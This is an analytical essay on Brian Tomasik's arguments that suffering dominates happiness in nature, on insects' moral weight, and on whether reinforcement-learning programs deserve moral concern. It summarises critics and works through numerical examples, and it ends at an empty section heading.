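# From wild-animal suffering to digital minds in the work of Brian Tomasik

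## Tomasik's argument that suffering outweighs happiness in nature

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist, trained in computer science, who writes about the suffering of animals, possible artificial minds and beings in the far future. According to the Wikipedia article *Brian Tomasik*, he launched his website in 2006 as Utilitarian Essays and renamed it Essays on Reducing Suffering in 2008. At first he published under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst, and some academic papers still cite him by that name. He helped found the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent future suffering. He holds a suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness.

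In his best-known essay, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), Tomasik argues that nature probably contains more suffering than happiness. The essay concerns animals that live outside human control and suffer from hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predators. In the journal version of the same title (2015), he is a little more cautious, writing that suffering "plausibly" dominates. He later applied similar reasoning to computer programs and the settlement of space, so flaws in the original argument could also affect that work.

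*Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. *Expected value* is the sum of the sizes of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a thousand larvae that each have a 10% chance of suffering count the same as a hundred larvae that are certain to suffer. Species that are *r-selected* produce very many offspring with little care, and most of those offspring die young. Fish, frogs and insects tend towards this pattern, while humans and zebras tend towards the opposite, called K-selection.

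### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Most wild animals are small and short-lived.
2. Most of their offspring die soon after birth or hatching.
3. Many of those offspring can already feel when they die.
4. A painful death outweighs whatever good a very brief life contained.

Tomasik's critics mostly accept the population facts. Adult horn flies live two to four weeks, and adult small mammals and birds live one to three years. In one season a starling lays 4–6 eggs, a bullfrog 6,000–20,000 and a scallop about two million. If the population stays level, an average of one offspring per parent survives to replace it, and the rest die before adulthood.

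Tomasik says that he would give up several years of his own life to avoid the average death in the wild, and infers that for most animals that live less than about three years, the suffering of death outweighs the happiness of life. He admits that this is controversial, but thinks he needs only the weaker claim that nearly all the expected happiness and suffering in nature belongs to small animals. The adults live for weeks or months and most of their young for days, which leaves little time for enough happiness to outweigh a painful death. On this argument, suffering in nature would exceed happiness even if all zebras and elephants had good lives.

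Tomasik also argues that natural selection limits how bad ordinary life can get, because an animal disabled by misery for months would have fewer offspring. Once death is certain, nothing the animal feels affects its reproduction, so the limit disappears. This shows only that deaths could be terrible, and there is some evidence that they are not. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) point out that pain can hinder escape, so selection may favour animals whose pain shuts off in an emergency, which would also reduce the suffering of those that fail to get away. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. Tomasik had allowed for endorphins in his essay. He replied that many prey animals go on struggling violently (he cites a video of a warthog that screams for about two and a half minutes), and that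 the same reasoning would excuse brutal slaughter on farms, which most animal-welfare scientists consider extremely painful.

### When the young begin to feel

An egg that dies before anything in it can feel adds no suffering to the total, so the argument depends on when feeling starts. Tomasik relies mainly on a 2005 European Food Safety Authority report on animals in experiments, which links the onset of awareness to how and where an embryo develops. Young that are well developed at birth, such as foals, probably feel pain earlier than young that are still developing, such as newborn marsupials. An active fetus in the womb could injure its mother or siblings, which is a reason for its awareness to stay suppressed. According to the report, mammals probably become conscious only when they start to breathe air. An embryo in a shell poses no such danger, and domestic chicks make controlled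 movements and respond to touch, sound and light three or four days before they hatch.

This guidance is weaker for the most numerous animals. The report recommends protecting fish, amphibians, cephalopods and decapod crustaceans once they can feed independently of the egg. This threshold is precautionary. It marks the stage at which the risk of suffering justifies protection, which requires less evidence than showing that the animals suffer. According to the report, most fish and amphibian larvae are poorly developed at hatching.

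Tomasik also cites evidence from behaviour. When researchers simulated a predator near skink eggs, the embryos hatched within seconds and sprinted an average of 40 centimetres. Female striped bass produce nearly half a million eggs on average, and the young begin feeding on small crustaceans a few days after hatching. Very young animals can therefore detect things and act on them, but this does not establish whether they feel anything. In the essay, Tomasik writes that a "significant fraction" of the young may be conscious when they die, while in the journal version he writes "nontrivial fraction".

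### A bullfrog's eggs

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the result depends on that fraction. Suppose a bullfrog lays 10,000 eggs in her life and the population is stable, so two of her offspring survive to breed and 9,998 die young. If 1% of those that die young, about 100, are sentient when they die, then for the total to break even, each survivor's life must contain about 50 times as much good as one early death contains bad.

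| Share of the young sentient at death | Sentient early deaths | Good needed per survivor, in units of one early death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 5 |
| 1% | about 100 | about 50 |
| 10% | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| 100% | 9,998 | 4,999 |

The requirement is proportional to the percentage, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. It also depends on clutch size. Tomasik's range for bullfrogs is per season, so every figure in the last column would triple for a female that breeds in three seasons.

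The calculation also treats a tadpole as either sentient or not, when its experience might be real but faint, and it counts all early deaths as equally bad. It leaves out what happened to the young before they died, the frogs that live for months and then fail to breed, and the enjoyment of the heron that ate them. It also gives only a requirement, without showing whether that requirement is met. Fifty to one may be easier to meet than it sounds, because a frog lives for years and a tadpole may die in minutes.

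### Judging another animal's life

Tomasik considers the objection that people misjudge animals' suffering by imagining themselves in the animal's place. A winter night that would be miserable for a person in a sweatshirt may be tolerable for an animal with fur and a burrow. Chronic stress uses energy, so selection should not favour constant hardship, and short-lived animals might suffer less from a given injury because they have less future to protect. He replies that people may also be biased towards underestimating suffering. His readers are warm, fed and safe, people tend to remember and anticipate their lives as better than they reported them at the time, and they associate "nature" with songbirds and gazelles when the typical wild animal is closer to an ant or a tiny fish. This is fair, but since the biases oppose each other and their sizes are unknown, everyone should be less confident,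 including Tomasik in his own conclusion.

Another objection is that animals with lives not worth living would kill themselves. Tomasik answers that most animals probably don't understand death, that they have no painless way to die, and that they discount the future. He adds that a will to live partly separate from pleasure and pain would spread, because animals without it leave fewer descendants. Hens in battery cages don't kill themselves either, and few people conclude that they are content, though caged animals may have fewer means of suicide. Tomasik also suggests that a young beetle's life before its death may be roughly neutral, so early suicide would gain it little. If so, such animals' lives are negative overall only because of how bad dying is.

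The philosopher Michael Plant disputes this in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Wild Animal Suffering*, using Tomasik's example of a zebra that dies by suffocation. If the zebra lives 25 years, has an otherwise pleasant life and takes six minutes to die, each minute of dying must be more than 2,190,000 times as bad as the average minute was good for its suffering to outweigh its happiness. Plant finds this hard to believe. In *Is There More Suffering Than Happiness in Nature*, Tomasik replies that wild zebras live closer to nine years on average, which would lower the figure to about 790,000, but he agrees that the correction makes little difference. He finds it "viscerally obvious" that a minute of being eaten alive by lions outweighs millions of minutes of mild happiness, though he guesses that most people would disagree with him.

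The zebra is the worst case for Tomasik, though. A fish larva that lives three days and takes ten minutes to die needs a ratio of only about 430. Plant anticipates this reply and calls it a bait and switch, because it uses the zebra to show how horrible dying is and then counts larvae, which may feel much less than zebras or nothing at all. Tomasik accepts that K-selected animals are generally more sentient, but thinks the greater number of r-selected animals more than makes up for it. Faint sentience would also shrink a larva's pleasures along with its pains, so it would make a bad short life count for less beside an adult's, but wouldn't make it a good one.

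Plant also objects that the argument includes the suffering of prey but leaves out the pleasure of predators, several of which may spend hours enjoying a single zebra carcass. This objection is somewhat persuasive for large prey but less so for small prey, since one fish may eat hundreds of larvae.

Plant's deeper objection is that nobody can know whether an animal's life was good on balance, though he thinks there may well be a fact about it. Two friends who disagree about which of two containers holds more water can weigh them, but no measurement or knowledge of biology would settle a disagreement about whether a zebra's life was good on balance. Tomasik goes further and denies that there is a fact. He compares asking whether a life contains more suffering than happiness to asking whether Alice is a better employee than Barbara, because the answer depends on the measure, and choosing the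 measure is a moral decision. He describes himself as "close to a strong negative utilitarian", someone who gives suffering much more weight than most utilitarians do, and on those values he finds it very clear that suffering outweighs happiness. He thinks it plausible that more than half of well-informed people would agree about nature as a whole, but calls this unclear.

Plant replied that this undermines the original argument, because if there is no fact about how pleasure compares with pain, Tomasik can't assert that there is more of one than of the other. This criticism of the published essay seems right, since neither version states that "probably" includes a moral choice about how to measure the two. The argument still supports the conditional claim that suffering outweighs happiness if the chosen measure ranks intense pain high enough. Plant's alternative is to start from how good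 or bad individuals report feeling. Tomasik then asked what score to give a person who would not accept one second of torture for any amount of happiness. A score of "minus infinity" would outweigh all other scores, and someone would have to choose any finite minimum.

### Ng's theorem and its correction

For a time, evolutionary theory seemed to show that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived this result in a 1995 paper, *Towards Welfare Biology*, and Tomasik cited it in both versions of his essay.

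Ng treated feelings as rewards and punishments that cost the body resources. Let each animal that reproduces enjoy an amount E, let each animal that fails suffer an amount S, and let there be n failures for every success. Producing these feelings costs C_E and C_S. Selection favours a wide gap between how success and failure feel, so it maximises E + S. Since failure happens n times as often, the budget to stay within is C_E + n·C_S. At the optimum,

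n · E′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

where the prime mark stands for the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would buy. Suffering is the more expensive item because it occurs more often, so each failure gets less of it. Ng assumed that the two cost curves are the same and concave, meaning that each further unit of cost buys less feeling than the last. From this he concluded that the reduction in S is never large enough to offset the number of failures, so that total suffering, nS, exceeds total enjoyment, E.

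That last step is wrong. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, gave a counterexample in which feeling equals cost to the power 3/4. This curve is concave, but at the optimum E = n³S. With 100 failures per success, one success then feels a million times as strong as one failure, and total enjoyment is ten thousand times total suffering. If the power is 1/3 instead, E is only ten times S, and total suffering is ten times total enjoyment. The totals are equal at a power of 1/2. More generally, suffering is sure to predominate if the *square* of the curve is concave, but there is no direct evidence on whether it is. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, by analogy with how people perceive changes in a stimulus. With that curve, the result depended on the size of the budget, and larger budgets shifted the balance towards suffering.

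Tomasik now notes the error in his essay and says that he has not looked into it in depth. His four premises never depended on the theorem, so he loses only a supporting proof. Groff (2019) wrote in *How much do wild animals suffer* that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates either. The correction does suggest a reason not to infer the amount of suffering directly from the number of deaths, because the model predicts that each death hurts less where early death is nearly certain.

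Lukas Gloor (2026) argues in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* that this prediction deserves little weight. He finds it plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and have little use for an undamaged leg. Baby sea turtles also die in large numbers, but the survivors need their limbs for 50 to 80 years, so they benefit from pain that teaches them to protect those limbs from the start. Selection can't delay that pain until the dangerous stage has passed. The argument also doesn't fit hunger, because an animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging. Nor does it fit the pain of internal parasites and arthritis, which may persist because removing it would bring too little reproductive benefit. Gloor quotes Groff as agreeing that such arguments deserve relatively low weight.

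*Most animals have bad lives*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, is blunter. It argues against starting with a model of the evolutionary function of feelings to find out whether a baby that lives for a week and then starves had a good life. This is a reasonable objection to such models, but anyone who looks at the week itself still has to weigh six tolerable days against the starvation, which is Plant's problem again.

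### The case for good lives

Heather Browning and Walter Veit, two philosophers who work on animal welfare, make the most developed case on the other side. They accept that wild animals suffer a lot but object that writers on the subject have barely considered their pleasures. Animals that get hungry and cold can also enjoy eating, being full and resting in a warm den. Many play, mate, explore and keep company, and birds seem to find singing pleasant in itself. Browning and Veit also suggest that merely being alive may feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing has more reason to stay alive. This is the most speculative part of their case, but it would matter most for larvae that die too soon to experience other pleasures.

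Browning and Veit say that the argument from numbers confuses how many lives are bad with how much suffering there is. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Oscar Horta, is an Atlantic cod that lays two million eggs. One in ten hatches, and each hatchling has a tenth of full sentience and suffers for ten seconds. Weighted for sentience, that makes 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. The two survivors live 16 years each. Even if the suffering rates 100 out of 100 and the survivors' lives only 0.1, pleasure outweighs suffering. The paper says it does so by "over 8x", but its own figures give about five. The example shows that a huge number of early deaths need not decide the total. The result is fragile, though, because suffering would outweigh pleasure if each hatchling suffered for 51 seconds instead of ten. Browning and Veit themselves say that, without measurements of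 welfare in the wild, the two sides are trading intuitions that can go either way.

### Where the biology stops

The cod example scores the worst suffering at 100 and a barely good life at 0.1, so it assumes, without measurement, that a minute of that suffering counts as much as a thousand minutes of that life. A similar assumption is implicit in the bullfrog calculation, as a few more invented figures show. If each surviving frog lives five years and each early death takes ten minutes, the two survivors live about 5.3 million minutes in total, while the 1% of the young that are sentient spend about 1,000 minutes in total dying.

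Field work can improve the estimates of clutch sizes, lifespans and causes of death. The 1% figure depends partly on biology and partly on a theory of what sentience requires. The exchange rate between dying and mild contentment is a judgement. At a thousand to one, as in the cod example, happiness outweighs suffering by about five to one. Tomasik's "millions of minutes" referred to a zebra, but if even one million applies to a tadpole, suffering outweighs happiness by about 190 to one.

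The rate also determines how much difference further research could make. At a thousand to one, suffering outweighs happiness if more than about 5% of the young are sentient, so a good study of tadpole nervous systems might change a reasonable person's mind. At a million to one, suffering outweighs happiness unless fewer than about one in 19,000 are sentient, so only a finding that practically no tadpoles are sentient would change the result.

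## How he extends moral concern to insects

Insects make up a large part of the small, short-lived population in Tomasik's argument about nature, but they are less certain to be sentient than fish or frogs. He gives two arguments for including them. The first uses expected value, multiplying a modest chance of sentience by an enormous population. The second uses graded sentience, his view that sentience comes in degrees, so the question is how sentient an insect is. He often uses both arguments at once, though they aren't easily reconciled.

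### A modest chance and a very large number

In his essay on wild animals, Tomasik puts the number of insects at 10^18, a billion billion, and says copepods, tiny crustaceans, are about as numerous in the oceans. Scientists still seriously debate whether insects suffer, so he thinks nobody should rule it out. With so many insects, even a small probability that they suffer gives a vast amount of expected suffering. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), he uses 10^19, a figure he had seen in dozens of sources without finding the original calculation.

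In *Brian Tomasik interviewed by Rhys Southan* (2013), he said he thought there was about a 50% chance that insects are sentient, and certainly not less than 5–10%. If they are, he would count one insect as about a twentieth of a human. At a 50% chance of sentience, each insect therefore counts, in expectation, as a fortieth of a human. With 10^18 insects and 8 billion people, there are 125 million insects per person, which together count as much as about 3 million people, or about 310,000 at a 5% chance of sentience.

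A 5% probability is large enough that the objection people often raise to expected-value arguments, that they rest on a minute chance of a colossal outcome, has little force here. The figure of one-twentieth for the intensity of an insect's experience is more doubtful. In his essay on wild animals, Tomasik concedes that his point would be weaker if the intensity of an animal's experience depended on how much neural tissue it devotes to pain.

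### Consciousness as a cluster of abilities

In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that "conscious" is a label for a cluster of physical processes that resemble one another, much as "table" is a label for a cluster of objects. A human brain reacts to injury, learns, remembers, passes information between its parts and models itself. An insect's brain may do some of this in a reduced form. Tomasik mostly doesn't think of consciousness as something insects either have or lack, which is what a 50% chance of sentience suggests.

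Tomasik supports this by imagining a human mind that loses one capacity at a time. Without language it would still matter a great deal. After enough further losses it would matter no more than a rock, yet he can find no single step at which all the value disappears. He adds an evolutionary version of the argument. If consciousness switched on at a definite point, then two completely unconscious parents had a child who grew up fully conscious, although parents and children differ very little.

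Small changes can have abrupt effects, as when water freezes. Tomasik replies that neuroscience has found no such jump between one species and the next. This is weak evidence, since researchers don't agree on what to look for. He also admits that general anaesthesia makes consciousness look all-or-nothing, but wonders whether it shuts off only the levels of the brain that could report and remember pain.

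If consciousness is a cluster of abilities, research can show which of them a cockroach has, but not how much each should count. Tomasik illustrates this with a made-up scoring formula that gives 1.5 points for having desires, 0.7 for having eyes and 0.3 for learning from reward. Two people could agree on every fact about the cockroach and still prefer different numbers, and no experiment would prove either wrong, so he calls the matter "fundamentally an issue for our hearts to decide". He still accepts limits on that decision, since he wants similar beings to receive similar concern, and nobody can give weight to an ability without knowing whether the animal has it.

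The philosopher Steve Torrance, whom Tomasik quotes, finds this absurd. Torrance knows that he is conscious, and anyone who denied it would be making a factual mistake, whatever their moral attitude towards him. Tomasik answers that such knowledge covers only one's own present experience. To call anyone else conscious, a person has to decide which similarities are relevant, and there is no sharp line between similar and dissimilar. That is a fair point about the difficulty of judging other minds, but someone could be unsure which similarities matter and still believe that there is a right answer. For people who believe this, Tomasik falls back on expected value. They can weight their concern for a being by the probability that it is sentient, whereas he weights his by its degree of sentience.

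Tomasik also distrusts any single test of consciousness. In a common test of self-awareness, researchers put a dab of dye on an animal's face and check whether it touches the spot when it looks in a mirror. A programmer could easily build a robot that does this. A few lines of code can also "reflect on" an internal variable named "mood" and print "smile" or "cry" depending on its value. He compares this problem to Campbell's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions. He recommends using many indicators, including reactions to injury, social awareness, emotion-like responses and signs of personality, because a trivial system is unlikely to have them all.

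### Recent experiments on insects

Biologists distinguish pain from *nociception*, the detection of harmful stimuli and the reflexes that follow. Nociception is well documented in insects. It is harder to show that insects also feel something unpleasant, and researchers have recently looked for responses that a simple reflex would not explain.

*Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* examines the nerve pathways behind immediate escape and longer-lasting avoidance in fruit flies. Its survey of earlier work lists several signs of unpleasant feeling in insects, including learned avoidance and a change in priorities after a harmful stimulus. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* reports that the ant *Lasius niger* shows allodynia, a pain response to something normally harmless, and hyperalgesia,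 an exaggerated response to something harmful. Both conditions are familiar from human chronic pain. In July 2026, the Norwegian journalist Bergstrøm reported in *Da forskerne svei følehornet til sirisser* that crickets reacted as if they felt pain after researchers burned their antennae.

Insects may also feel pleasure. Vazquez (2026) reports in *¿Los insectos tienen emociones?* that a Chinese-led team found that bumblebees make different facial movements in response to tastes they like and dislike, which suggests internal states similar to those of mammals. If so, insects' enjoyment counts as well as their pain, so evidence that they are sentient doesn't by itself show that their lives are bad.

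None of this proves that insects feel pain, and the ant paper acknowledges that such indicators can only make it more likely. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a review, notes that most experiments use a few laboratory species such as fruit flies, and that few combine behaviour with recordings from the nervous system. It still finds enough evidence to justify precautions when farms kill insects. In November 2026, Veit and 125 other academics and professionals asked British ministers to set up a process for reviewing new evidence of sentience (Veit 2026, *Breaking News*). Britain legally recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in 2022, but it has no established procedure for deciding when to consider insects.

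These findings make Tomasik's lower bound of 5–10% look reasonable. They don't reveal how much a sentient insect's pain matters beside a human's.

### How much one insect counts

There is no agreed figure for an insect's moral weight, and Tomasik's figures vary. Besides the twentieth he gave in his interview, he has suggested that an insect's moral weight might be within a factor of 150 of a human's, a chicken's within a factor of 4 and a dog's within a factor of 2, though he said he was "just making up numbers". Elsewhere he guesses that one human's suffering might count as much as that of thousands of insects.

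Many people's first thought is to judge how much an animal matters by its brain size. Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* presents Tomasik's arguments for and against this. In favour of giving larger brains more weight, he cites the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who imagines a "Mouse+" whose brain contains a whole mouse brain plus a lot of extra machinery, which presumably counts for something. Tomasik also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which someone slides an insulating sheet down the middle of a computer brain's wires, turning one circuit into two identical ones. If that doesn't increase the total amount of experience, each half must have half as much as the original, so the thicker brain counted for more. Bostrom thinks the sheet creates a second mind.

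To argue against weighting moral concern by brain size, Tomasik compares Harry, a human, with Sam, a snail. While exercising, Harry receives 50 pain signals from his knee alone but also 500 pleasant signals, so he barely notices the pain. Sam receives the same number of pain signals but only 5 pleasant ones, and recoils. Taken to its limit, however, this reasoning would also apply to a branch predictor, a circuit in a computer chip that guesses which instruction comes next. Nobody thinks a wrong guess is a tragedy, even though it is the worst thing that can happen to the circuit.

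Tomasik takes a position between the two. He thinks small brains deserve more weight per neuron because they are more efficient. Researchers have counted, for example, 59 distinct behaviours in honeybee workers and 22 in moose. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but Tomasik feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much. That corresponds to weighting animals by their neuron count raised to the power 2/5. *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* disputes the whole approach, which commonly rests on the assumptions that the capacity to process information is what matters morally and that neuron counts are a guide to it.

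The table compares 10^18 insects with 8 billion humans. In the rows based on neurons, each insect is counted as having 100,000 neurons, the number in a fruit fly, and each human as having 86 billion.

| Rule for weighing an insect | Weight of one insect (human = 1) | All insects compared with all humans |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's 2013 interview | 1/20 | about 6 million times as much |
| His invented figure | 1/150 | about 800,000 times |
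| Neuron count to the power 2/5 | about 1/240 | about 530,000 times |
| Square root of neuron count | about 1/930 | about 135,000 times |
| Neuron count | 1/860,000 | about 145 times |
| Break-even weight | 1/125 million | equal |
| Square of neuron count | about 1/740 billion | about 1/5,900 |

Insects collectively outweigh humans unless moral weight rises considerably faster than the number of neurons. The two totals are equal if moral weight is proportional to neuron count raised to a power of about 1.36. If it is proportional to neuron count itself, insects together are still about seven times as important as humans, even with only a 5% chance that insects are sentient. Using 10^19 insects would multiply every figure in the last column by ten.

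This result holds as long as one of these rules is roughly right. However, it compares only how much the two populations matter in total, not how much anyone could do for either of them.

### The two-envelopes problem

If someone who can't decide between these weights averages them, the result depends on whether worth is measured in humans or in insects. Suppose an insect has an even chance of counting as much as a human or a millionth as much. Measured in humans, an insect is worth either 1 or 0.000001, which averages to about 1/2. Measured in insects, a human is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, which averages to about 500,000, so an insect is worth only about 1/500,000 of a human.

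The difference affects what to do. Suppose a person could spare either one human or 1,000 insects from a similar pain. With the same probabilities, the insects are worth 500 people when value is measured in humans, but only 1/500 of a person when it is measured in insects.

In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Tomasik compares this to a puzzle in which a similar calculation seems to show that a person choosing between two envelopes of money should always swap. He thinks the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. For example, someone who cares only about how often certain pleasure neurons fire might know the figure for a human but not for an elephant. The human's value is fixed, so she can use it as her unit and average over the elephant's possible values. Using the elephant as the unit gives the wrong answer because its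 value differs between the possible cases, so the unit changes size.

When the uncertainty is moral, there is no fixed unit for measuring moral weight. If an insect counts a millionth as much as a human, one can write the human as 1 and the insect as 0.000001, or the human as 1,000,000 and the insect as 1. Both versions lead to the same choices, just as prices in pounds and pence do. But they give different results when averaged with the view that humans and insects count equally, so the average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

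For whole populations, both calculations in this example still favour insects, by about 60 million to one in human units and 250 to one in insect units. If the lower weight is a billionth instead of a millionth, the calculation in human units still favours insects by about 60 million to one, but the one in insect units favours humans by four to one.

Multiplying by a 50% chance of sentience, as Tomasik does in his interview, is legitimate if the doubt is about what happens in an insect's brain. But on his view of consciousness, part of the doubt must be about which kinds of brain activity to care about, and he says this kind of doubt should not go into an expected value. Graded sentience therefore weakens the simple multiplication that first made insects look so important.

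*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes treating the problem as uncertainty about facts, relative to what people experience directly, so that a person's own pain is the fixed unit. This seems right if there is a fact about how an insect's pain compares with one's own. If Tomasik is right that the comparison is partly a choice, then using one's own pain as the unit is part of that choice.

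Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has a faction and the factions bargain over how to spend his time and money. A faction that counts insects as equals would probably get part of the budget to spend on insects, and a faction that thinks they hardly matter would spend its share elsewhere. This avoids the arbitrary average but makes the huge ratios in the table less decisive, since a faction with half the seats wouldn't get 99.9% of the money just because the numbers it uses are larger.

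### Muehlhauser's objection

Luke Muehlhauser challenged the idea of graded sentience while investigating, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which beings deserve moral concern. *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) records that both men think consciousness is a physical process that comes in many varieties and has no sharp boundary. But Muehlhauser thinks a system has no consciousness at all unless certain features interact in the right way. Tomasik thinks each feature adds some consciousness and that nothing has exactly zero.

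His reason comes from his view of concepts. He pictures "conscious" as a region in a space of possible things, with typical examples near its centre. The further something is from the centre, the worse it fits, but nothing is so far away that it doesn't fit at all. A human might fit the concept 99% and an electron 0.01%, just as a turtle might fit "mammal" 0.1%. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) accepts that this is a form of panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some extent.

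Muehlhauser replied that nobody uses other concepts this way. He argued that an electron is not very slightly furniture, and that loving contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine gives a person no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs. He called Tomasik's view a special case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

Tomasik agreed that ordinary speech ignores such poor fits, but argued that they matter to an agent trying to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an electron counts as a tiny fraction of a table, because there are about 10^80 electrons in the universe. But the agent could reasonably decide that an electron counts for zero, since a concept can have vague boundaries and still not apply at all to things far outside them. Muehlhauser therefore seems to have the stronger argument here.

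Muehlhauser's objection applies mainly to things much simpler than insects and does less to weaken the case for insects themselves. He said that he would need to understand better how an insect's brain functions before he knew whether his concern extended to it. That leaves him uncertain about insects, and the expected-value argument requires only uncertainty.

### Thermostats, proteins and rivers

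If pursuing a goal is one of the things that matter, many things qualify, including a thermostat, which responds to the temperature to keep it near a target. Tomasik points out that a protein folds in a way that minimises its energy, and that even moving particles follow paths that physicists describe as minimising a quantity called action. He accepts that these might have some moral weight, but says it could be "exceedingly minuscule". He is fairly sure that he cares about thermostats extremely little or not at all. He doesn't want to worry about the currents in a river unless someone shows him how the moving water resembles something he already cares about. Concern is also limited, so caring more about abstract processes means caring less about animals that are being eaten alive.

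Giving electrons minuscule weights is not enough to solve the problem, because his case for insects was that a small weight multiplied by a large number can be large. At 1/150 of a human's weight each, all the insects on Earth count as much as about 7 million billion humans. The universe's electrons would match that if each had a weight of about 7 × 10^-65. A limited budget doesn't help either, since someone who maximises total moral weight would spend the whole budget on electrons.

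Tomasik finds it unappealing that suffering in fundamental physics could dominate everything else, and told Muehlhauser that to some extent he would like to limit his concern to, for example, complex vertebrates. He again compromises through the parliament, giving that wish some of the seats. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding agrees that nobody can definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or in the simplest physical processes, but gives reasons to doubt it.

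Another possibility, which came up in the conversation with Muehlhauser, is to treat weights below some very small cutoff as zero. That would exclude electrons, but someone has to choose the cutoff, and it could exclude insects too. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, a fruit fly would count if its weight is 1/150 but not if its weight is proportional to its number of neurons.

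## From insects to reinforcement-learning programs

Tomasik's case for moral concern about insects rests on what their brains do, and a computer can do some of the same things. He thinks it doesn't matter that an insect is made of cells and a computer of silicon, and in 2014 he argued that some existing programs deserved a very small amount of moral concern.

### Neurons and chips

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. Scientists replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that behave identically, so her thinking and behaviour don't change. If they did this while she was unconscious, she would wake up unable to tell which kind of neurons she had. Tomasik generalises this into the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, which holds that if you can't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain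 you are, the two deserve equal moral weight.

On this criterion, it doesn't matter whether memories are stored in neural connections or on a disk, or whether sights and sounds come from the world or from a simulation. Tomasik extends it, with some reluctance, to a program that tracks every particle in a person's body as a long list of numbers. He doesn't extend it to a giant lookup table, which stores a ready-made response to every possible situation. The table could behave exactly like a person, but he thinks it probably isn't conscious, because it retrieves answers without the process that would normally produce them. To exclude it, he has to say that there may be no "you" in the table. The criterion therefore depends on what he calls a hidden assumption, since it works only once someone has decided which systems contain a "you".

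In July 2016 he added his own criticism, calling the criterion "slightly inadequate". It is unclear what telling two minds apart involves. A Windows computer can correctly print that it isn't running a Mac operating system, while a person with severe aphasia may be unable to state anything. It is also unclear how detailed a copy has to be. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the philosopher Jonathan Birch discussed a concrete case of this problem, whether a simulated fruit-fly brain would be as sentient as the real one. No one can use the criterion to settle that without first deciding how faithful the simulation must be.

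Some philosophers think consciousness depends on the chemistry of living brains. If they are right, the woman with the chips might lose her experiences while continuing to report them. Tomasik finds this the least plausible theory. He argues that chemistry doesn't explain why people find consciousness puzzling, and that a machine running the same algorithms would report the same puzzlement. His argument is a good reason not to rule out silicon minds, though it doesn't show that the machine's reports would be true.

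The criterion is little help with ordinary software because it compares versions of one person's brain, and no one could wake up unsure whether she was a pole-balancing program. To include such programs, Tomasik had to argue from partial resemblance.

### The 2014 argument

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik argues as follows:

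1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to welfare a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. RL programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
3. Those operations are relevant to an agent's welfare.
4. RL programs of the time therefore deserved a very small but non-zero degree of concern.

The first premise is the graded view that Tomasik also applies to insects. To illustrate it, he imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. Its program selects the reading whose reward is furthest from its usual level and broadcasts it to the program's other parts, which adjust the robot's behaviour and keep a record. This roughly satisfies global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Tomasik thinks the robot is "marginally sentient" and admits that most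 people would disagree. They could reasonably conclude from the example that such a loose version of the theory leaves something out.

The second premise has the best evidence behind it. Many RL programs learn from the *reward-prediction error*, the difference between how well things went and how well the program expected them to go:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the program was in, and s′ is the one it moved to. V(s) and V(s′) are its predictions of the total future reward from each. r is the reward it received on the way, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, such as 0.99, which makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than predicted, and the program becomes more likely to repeat the action, while a negative δ makes it less likely to.

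An earlier essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering includes a small program that learns to walk home along a pavement with ten positions and earns a reward of 10 when it arrives. The program stores a prediction for each step instead of each position, but the calculation is otherwise the same. Tomasik named the variable for δ "dopamine". On the first walk the program predicts no reward, so δ is 10 when it gets home, and it raises its prediction for the last step to about 0.21. On the second walk, δ at home is about 9.79. Over later walks the predictions spread back to earlier steps, and the number of steps taken to get home falls from 109 on the first walk to 13 on the sixth.

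The name "dopamine" refers to the discovery in neuroscience that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave much like δ, rising when an outcome is better than an animal expected. Tomasik calls the two "precisely analogous" in his 2014 paper. He is more careful in an earlier essay, where he quotes a review's statement that only a few dopamine neurons produce the right kind of error signal and that the brain may not meet the formula's strict timing requirements. He is confident that brains use some form of RL, which is all the second premise needs.

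### Learning and pleasure

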